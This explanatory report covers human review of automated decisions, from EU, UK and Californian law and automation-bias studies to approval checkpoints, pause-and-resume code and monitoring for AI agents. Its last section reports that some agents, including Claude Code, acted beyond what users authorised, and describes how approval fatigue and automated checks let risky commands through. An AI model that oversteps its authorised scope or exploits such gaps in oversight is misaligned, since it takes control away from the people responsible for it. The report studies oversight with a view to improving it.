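The amended timetable, quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A claimant who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today could expect the office to reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. That argument would be reasonable, but it would leave her unable to use the right until December 2027.

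The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, cites the "delayed preparation" of technical standards and the late setup of national supervision as reasons for the delay. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard for human oversight, a provider must work out for itself what "effectively overseen" requires, and it may not learn whether it was right until a regulator investigates.

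The Omnibus amended the AI Act and two product-safety laws, on aviation and machinery, but did not change Article 22. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as one strand of a wider package that the Commission published in November 2025. In another strand, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The list would matter less than it seems, because the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The contract wording would give lenders and other companies more room to automate, but it would not help a benefits office, which has no contract with its claimants.

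### Three tests of human involvement

None of these EU provisions defines how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. European data protection authorities have said that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned this into a set of questions in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It announced the finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

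In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers consider all the relevant information, including facts the algorithm doesn't have, and whether they can disregard, correct or add to its data. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The regulator also asks about workload, timing and authority. It warns that its questions are not a checklist and that reviewers can be biased too.

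The same authority has considered a case very similar to that of the benefits office. Advising on the selection tools of the Dutch tax, benefits and customs services, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) concluded that agencies may select people by automated risk scoring without a specific law if they meet certain conditions. They must assess and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically. A ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, adds that agencies may use the selection only to judge whether to take steps such as making enquiries, and that there must be meaningful human intervention before the person faces any consequences.

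The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British law now calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision results from profiling. The law restricts such decisions less than EU law does. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by computer alone if it informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This moves the guaranteed human involvement from before the decision to after it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

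California has the most compact test. Under its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using such technology must comply from January 2027. The test covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but it leaves out whether the person is rested or has any reason to favour the machine. The rules do not apply to public agencies, so a benefits office can use them only for comparison.

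### Which arrangements would pass

The following table applies the tests to four ways of running the benefits office. The answers are interpretations of the rules, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Arrangement | EU, Article 22 | UK | California's definition, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment stops after 48 hours unless a reviewer objects | Fails when nobody reviews the claim, unless a law authorises it | Solely automated when nobody reviews the claim, but generally allowed with safeguards | No human involvement when nobody reviews the claim |
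| A reviewer must confirm, but sees only "Fraud risk: high" and confirms nearly every flag | Probably fails, with the same exception | Probably still solely automated, so the safeguards apply | No human involvement |
| A reviewer must confirm after checking the inputs and the file, and can correct mistakes | Probably passes | Meaningful involvement | Human involvement |
| A flag leads only to an enquiry, and payment continues until a reviewer has considered the reply | Passes, and fits the Dutch advice if the office has checked for discrimination | Meaningful involvement | Human involvement |

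The second arrangement includes a human reviewer, but it probably still fails because she has only the score to judge by. To reach the third arrangement, the office would have to show her the three inputs, let her correct the address count, and give her enough time to review the inputs and make any correction.

The fourth arrangement is the safest legally and the best for honest claimants, who keep their income during the enquiry. It costs more, because the office keeps paying 80 fraudulent claims a month until reviewers reach them. An office that finds this too expensive could ask parliament to authorise automatic stops. The CJEU has said that such a law must oblige the office to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination, and must give claimants at least the right to human intervention, to put their case and to challenge the decision. The first arrangement could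 then be lawful.

An office that claims to have human review must be able to prove it, because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. The log for claim 4471 reads "file not opened", which would settle the question against the office. If the log showed that a reviewer had opened the file, read it for half an hour and confirmed the flag, it would be good evidence of involvement, even if she had missed the corrected spelling. The legal tests concern whether she had the opportunity to catch the mistake, and experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers do catch such mistakes.

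## How well human reviewers catch errors

Governments often allow algorithms in sensitive decisions on the condition that a person can overrule them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for this kind of oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

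Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably recognise a computer's mistakes and correct them without adding new ones, as these policies require. Because lawmakers assume that people can do this, agencies get to use algorithms that nobody would trust without a reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the staff who operate the system, not the managers who chose it.

Some of his evidence comes from real workplaces. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people the software had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

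Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may only support a result the judge would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. This is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning, though it doesn't show that judges use scores badly.

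The invented benefits office wrongly flags 320 honest claimants a month. If its reviewers clear half of them, 160 lose their payment. If they clear a tenth, 288 do. Even the weaker reviewers help 32 people, compared with software that stops every flagged payment. But if parliament allowed automatic stops only because the office promised human review, those 288 people would have kept their payments without that promise. Green's complaint about false security depends on comparing reviewed stops with no automatic stops, rather than with unreviewed ones.

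The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. All of them could fail in the benefits office:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A postal strike makes thousands of documents late |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It scores a claimant who has just left hospital like any other |
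| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | "Fraud risk: high" affects how a reviewer reads the file |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Reviewers confirm whatever the model flags |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | A reviewer fears blame if she clears a fraudster |
| People and machines work better together | A reviewer trusts the score when it is wrong and doubts it when it is right |
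| Reviewers have the means to override | The "clear" button has no effect |
| Explanations improve oversight | A tidy list of reasons makes a wrong flag convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Managers don't repair the address count because reviewers are there to catch mistakes |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told them when to excuse a late document |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Their attention fades late in the day |
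| Reviewers have fitting intentions | A target for stopped payments rewards them for leaving flags alone |

The EDPS also quotes Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer. She called this an impossible task. The check is more feasible when the operator knows something the computer doesn't, such as what an employer said on the telephone.

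### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias takes two forms. A benefits reviewer makes an error of commission by upholding a fraud flag despite seeing proof in the file that the claimant was honest. An official who overlooks an obvious fraud because the system didn't flag it makes an error of omission. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a system's good advice, often after seeing it get something wrong.

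Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, they asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, but they had set its recommendations by hand so that it was correct for 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, then 50 per cent, and finally none.

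With this help, participants classified 81 per cent of the first ten sounds correctly and 58 per cent of the last ten. Afterwards only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

The experiment also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This did not improve their results overall. In the last block they got 52 per cent right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent.

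The answers people gave before seeing the advice stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. But people's confidence in those answers fell, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, and the mismatch may have confused people as much as the wrong advice did. Everyone also went through the blocks in the same order. But the experiment as a whole qualifies Green's argument. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block, where it was nearly always right, and better than the AI in the other three, so they corrected some of its errors. In those three blocks, however,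 they did even better before they saw its advice.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

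| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

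Doctors can also disregard an AI that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of them showing a severely narrowed valve. The AI identified every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases without it, and only slightly fewer with it. Most of the errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and they persisted even when the AI had indicated the correct diagnosis. The cardiologists did become faster and more consistent with the AI.

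### Whether a person improves on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The results are given in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance relative to how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

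| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly without generative AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure for the second comparison comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The 2026 paper is also a preprint, and only small samples of the agents' work were checked by hand. But the two analyses use almost entirely different studies, so their agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible.

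The average in the 2024 analysis combines a gain of 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI with a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

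This weakens the case for putting reviewers over a system that outperforms them. The benefits office has more reason for optimism if it lets its reviewers make enquiries the model can't make. A reviewer who has only the score and the form is probably in a situation more like the hotel review task than the bird task.

### When the reviewer is biased too

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this with 1,411 professionals in personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed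 money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at the sums or repaid more.

One group of professionals chose without help. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

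The warning made little difference, because participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Participants who chose alone somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants followed the AI more when it matched their preferences and overrode it to suit those preferences. As a result, the discriminatory AI influenced them, and the fair one only partly corrected them.

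The payment scheme may have contributed, because it rewarded good predictions and not fairness, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two on the researchers' data. Real employers may create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, concluded that organisations should also monitor the outcomes of decisions made with AI instead of relying on individual checks alone.

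### Do explanations help?

In many experiments, explanations have made no difference or have done harm, even though a list of the inputs that raised a claimant's score should make a wrong input easier to find. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When an AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Green cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. He also cites a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations increased trust even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The Parliament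 Magazine reports another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after they had received an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds.

An explanation of an automated decision adds no evidence about the case, but it can make a wrong decision more persuasive. For example, if software flags a benefits claim and cites "three address changes", the reviewer has a reason to believe the flag unless she can look up the claimant's moves.

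Telling people the correct answer after each case may matter as much. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with this feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31, but when they got both, the combination did better by 0.30.

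The positive result is uncertain because it comes from only 24 measurements, and plausible values range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. But the idea is plausible, because people can't learn when to distrust an explanation if they never find out which ones were misleading. The benefits office gives its reviewers no feedback of this kind, and any it did arrange would often arrive weeks later. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or unreliable feedback.

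### Where staff did catch the errors

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the risk that a child will have to leave home is scored 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

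The county later discovered a fault that had given the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of other values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Workers had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

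The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could consult the county's records on the family, so they could form a view without the score. Claim 4471's reviewers had only "Fraud risk: high". Allegheny's workers also used the tool in their daily jobs, unlike volunteers who use an unfamiliar program for an hour.

The study doesn't show that staff made the right decision about each child. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, and the model itself could be mistaken. Some scores differed because facts about a case changed between the call and the recalculation. Most of the errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would respond if the tool failed badly. Green mentions this research as an exception, but it may be a better guide to how people review decisions in a well-informed office than laboratory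 studies in which they have little more information than the machine.

### Reviews in name only

Some reviewers at work barely look at the cases, unlike participants in an experiment. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. At that speed, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours of doctors' time, and the benefits office's reviewers would need eight minutes a month for their 400 flags.

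Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna rejects may still have to pay the bill. If the program applies a simple rule correctly, a doctor may have little to add, but then the company shouldn't present the doctor's signature as a medical judgement. Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

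Staff may hurry because their employer wants them to. The EDPS says that many employees formally responsible for checking Robodebt's notices processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy. Training them to recognise automation bias would have done little while those targets stayed in place.

### Measuring what a reviewer adds

An office's override records show how often reviewers disagree with the system. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is right.

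Frequent overrides don't prove that reviewers are careful either. Suppose the benefits office compares a month of careful review with a month in which its reviewers toss a coin for each flag:

| | Careful review | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants cleared, out of 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Fraudsters cleared, out of 80 | 8 | 40 |
| Total overrides | 168 | 200 |

Deciding by coin toss produces more overrides and helps the same number of honest people, but it lets five times as many fraudsters through. To tell whether its reviewers do better than a coin toss, the office needs to know how often they clear wrong flags and how often they clear correct ones. Appeals can't supply those figures, because many people who lose a payment never appeal.

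Airports deal with a similar problem through a technique called Threat Image Projection. Their X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into the images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one. This keeps screeners alert and lets the airport measure how many threats they notice.

The benefits office could copy this by disguising old claims whose outcome it knows and adding them to the reviewers' queue, with the stop instruction disabled. If reviewers cleared 6 of 20 wrongly flagged test claims, its best estimate would be that they clear 30 per cent of such flags. At that rate, they would save 96 honest claimants' payments in a normal month and let the system stop 224. With only 20 tests, though, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 15 and 52 per cent. If reviewers had still cleared 30 per cent after a year,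 with 240 tests, the range would narrow to about 25 to 36 per cent. The office would also need fraudulent test claims to find out how often reviewers clear those.

The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones. If every test claim has an absurd birth date, reviewers will do well in the tests and still miss a wrongly corrected street name. The tests also take reviewers' time, and staff may resent them if managers use the results to punish individuals.

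Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the score could help here too, even though it didn't make Schlicker and colleagues' participants more accurate. The office could then count how often reviewers switch from a right answer to the machine's wrong one.

### Better jobs, prior approval and second opinions

Green opposes dropping reviewers and letting software decide alone. He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm in writing before using it and supply evidence that the planned human review works. The public must then be able to examine the justification, and the agency needs democratic approval to proceed. A policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or increases the harm.

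This would put the burden of proof on the managers who choose the system. Robodebt's managers would have had difficulty passing such a test. But approval before launch can't guarantee later performance, because a system may deteriorate, as Schlicker and colleagues' AI did, or reviewers may become careless. Their experiment also suggests that individual doctors would have difficulty noticing a gradual decline. A hospital or developer that compares results across thousands of patients has a better chance of noticing it, so the office would have to repeat its tests after approval.

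To improve the reviewer's job, the EDPS recommends stable working conditions, enough time, protection for staff who override the system, and training that includes examples of its failures. It cites research in which direct exposure to such failures reduced automation bias. Green cites a review that found the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Both findings can be true, since training may reduce the bias without removing it. Allegheny suggests that access to independent information may help more than further warnings about trusting the computer.

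An office can also have a second person check the first reviewer's decision, or judge the case without knowing that decision, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. Suppose each benefits reviewer clears 30 per cent of wrong flags and either can clear a claim alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will clear 51 per cent, and 157 honest claimants will lose their payment instead of 224. However, two people who see the same incomplete information on screen will tend to miss the same mistakes, and in the worst case the second reviewer will clear no additional wrong flags. A second review also doubles the work and gives fraudulent claims two chances to be cleared.

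Groups can be more varied than two colleagues at neighbouring desks. Johann Laux, drawing on democratic theory, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or mistaken. His principles include collective decisions and limited terms for supervisors, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation running the system. The EDPS also wants workers' representatives and affected communities to help design and deploy such systems. A panel that met monthly would be too late to save this week's payment on claim 4471, but a former claimant on it might be the first to ask why so many of the flagged people had recently moved house.

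## Approving and stopping the actions of AI agents

The benefits office's software runs the same instructions in the same order for every claim, so its reviewers always act at the same step. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, and the order of those actions is not fixed. Suppose the office asks an agent to find out whether the office stopped the payment on claim 4471 by mistake and, if so, to put things right. The agent might start by reading the claimant's file, checking the records program's edit history or writing to her employer. Nobody can list its steps beforehand, and it may take different ones on a second run.

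The program that runs the agent can still be short:

```
while not finished:
    action = model.choose_next(task, results_so_far)
    result = run(action)
    results_so_far.add(result)
```

In the office's original code, a tracer could find the line that stops a payment. Here the same line, `run(action)`, carries out everything from opening a file to sending money. A programmer can't add a reviewer after step 7, because step 7 could be anything. But every action passes through that line, so she can add checks there that depend on the kind of action:

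```
def run(action):
    log(action)
    if action.kind not in permitted:
        return "refused"
    if action.kind in needs_approval and not approved(action):
        return "refused"
    return carry_out(action)
```

Someone has to write the two lists, `permitted` and `needs_approval`, before the agent starts. These lists serve the same purpose as the threshold and the 48 hours in the older system.

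### One task, four kinds of action

Suppose the agent reads the claimant's file and the edit history, drafts a letter to her, changes her address count from three to two, and sends the 500 euros she missed. The office could place these controls around it:

| Action | Permission limit | Approval or pause | Log | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | This claim only, without the power to change anything | None | Which files it opened | Impossible once information has leaked |
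| Draft a letter | Can save drafts but not send them | None until someone sends it | Each version | Restore an earlier draft |
| Change a record | The address count on this claim only | A clerk sees the old and new values | Both values, the evidence and the clerk's name | Restore the old value and rescore the claim |
| Send a payment | At most 500 euros, to the account on file | A reviewer approves the amount and the account | Amount, account, time and reviewer | Cancel it before the bank sends it, or ask for the money back |

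An undo function helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. The wrong address count on claim 4471 was easy to reverse, but the claimant lost her payment because nobody noticed it.

An instruction such as "never pay more than 500 euros" is not a dependable limit on an AI agent, because in 2026 some agents acted beyond the scope that people had authorised. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The May 2026 update adds that for riskier actions it is better to build the limit into the tool. For example, a payment program can reject any payment over 500 euros, whatever instructions the agent has.

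Sorting actions by kind works less well when one tool can do almost anything. An agent that controls a web browser may only "click" and "type", whether it is reading the news or transferring money. Coding agents have the same problem with the command line, where one command can list files and another can delete them. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files without approval but has to ask before it edits them or runs commands. An approval to edit files lasts for one session, while an approval to run a command can be permanent. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

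### Saving the work, waiting and resuming

A reviewer may take hours to answer a request, and the agent's program shouldn't have to keep running all that time or lose its work if the computer restarts. LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, has a function called `interrupt` for this purpose. In the benefits office, the payment step might look like this in simplified form:

```
def pay_claimant(state):
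    answer = interrupt("Pay 500 euros on claim 4471?")
    if answer == "approve" and not already_paid(state.claim):
        send_payment(state.claim, 500)
```

According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the framework's documentation, the pause works as follows:

1. The program reaches `interrupt` and stops.
2. LangGraph saves the state of the work, including the results so far, under an identifying label called a thread ID.
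3. The office's own software shows the question to the reviewer.
4. LangGraph waits indefinitely.
5. When the reviewer answers, the office's software calls the program again with the same thread ID, and her answer becomes the value of `answer`.

The reviewer can also change the action before approving it. In LangChain's example of an agent that sends email, the reviewer can correct the recipient or the text.

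When a paused step resumes, LangGraph restarts it from its first line, so any code above `interrupt` runs again. Suppose that code corrects the address count from three to two by subtracting one. The second run would then reduce the count to one. Setting the count to two would be safe, because repeating it has no further effect. LangChain recommends placing such changes after the pause where possible.

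The facts can also change while the agent waits. If an official pays the claimant on Tuesday and the reviewer approves the agent's request on Wednesday, the claimant could get the money twice. The code therefore checks `already_paid` after the approval. LangChain likewise advises checking prices, stock levels and policies again after approval.

The office still needs a rule for requests that nobody answers, such as passing them to another reviewer, which `interrupt` alone doesn't supply.

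### How many actions to approve

Suppose the agent handles 20 such cases a day and takes 50 actions in each, including one change to a record and one payment.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Reviewers' time | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes, at 30 seconds each | The agent waits |
| Approve only payments | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes, at 5 minutes each | The agent waits before paying |
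| Watch, with a stop button | None | As long as the agent runs | The agent continues |

Under the first arrangement, which looks the strictest, reviewers would spend the same 30 seconds on each payment as on each opened file. Over 20 working days, these checks would take 167 of the two reviewers' 280 hours. That would leave 17 minutes for each of the month's 400 fraud flags, compared with 37 minutes if they approved only payments and 42 if they approved nothing.

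The second arrangement lets earlier mistakes through. The agent may have changed the wrong record before a reviewer sees the payment request, and the payment may look correct because it matches that record. The office could show her the record change, its edit history, and the payment on one screen, and have the agent wait for her approval before doing either. She would still get only 20 requests a day.

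Watching an agent work suits tasks that are slow or easy to reverse, such as drafting. Any intervention requires enough time to act, and a payment may take only a second to send. The office could hold each payment for an hour, but that would create another veto window.

IMDA also describes a mixed arrangement in which a person approves significant steps, such as any change to a database, and can pause the agent or take over its work at any time.

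### What users do with approval requests

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company's engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

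A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests concern harmless commands. An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

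Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which uses another AI model to allow safe actions and block risky ones. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only 6 that it missed, so adding a human approver would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and customers who let an agent run for longer have more reason to use it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. The check also did worse on real cases, missing 17 per cent of 52 occasions when Claude Code had gone further than its user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic's engineers wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to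 the check is "arguably a regression". The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

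Many users had already stopped approving each action. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

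These figures are consistent with users moving from approving agents' actions to watching them, but they don't measure how well people watch. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users give agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. And the group with 750 uses excludes people who gave up on the product earlier.

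Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. The difference suggests that they read plans and pay more attention to them than to single actions. It doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch, since they may reject a plan simply because they want something different. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and about 20 per cent of the decisions on how to carry the plans out.

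### Singapore's four kinds of checkpoint

IMDA's framework, published in January 2026, advises organisations to choose the points at which an agent needs human approval. It is guidance, not law. It names four kinds of checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law | Changing a claimant's record |
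| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | Sending the letter or the 500 euros |
| Unusual behaviour | Using a database outside the agent's work | Opening a different person's claim |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a certain amount | A reviewer asks to see every payment over 200 euros |

A programmer can write most of these into the `needs_approval` list. Unusual behaviour is harder to specify, because someone first has to work out what is usual. One of IMDA's examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median, which a program can calculate. The benefits office would need records of many cases before it could say how many files an agent normally opens.

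IMDA also advises keeping requests short and clear. A reviewer who gets a 300-line log will probably not read it, but "Approve payment?" gives her too little information to decide. For a complicated task, she may do better to edit the agent's plan before the agent starts.

The May version suggests showing reviewers a confidence score or the risk of an action. That could help, but reviewers may misread it as easily as they misread the fraud score. IMDA also recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures can prompt an investigation, but override rates are as hard to interpret here as they are for fraud flags.

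If no supervisor is reachable, the updated framework suggests that the system deny the action by default. This is sensible for most payments, but on claim 4471 it would prolong the harm the agent was supposed to repair.

In one of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The payment system blocks anything outside the authorised scope. A ceiling on the total would not catch a swap of two employees' salaries, so the office would also need to check individual payments.

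### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi think better-placed approval requests will not be enough. Their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that current agents are difficult to oversee and that using them for a long time weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

A person using an AI agent must judge whether each action is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later, while also finishing her own work. The agent produces plans, tool requests and results faster than she can read them. Most interfaces show what the agent is processing rather than what she needs to know, and after repeated requests she learns to click "approve" without checking.

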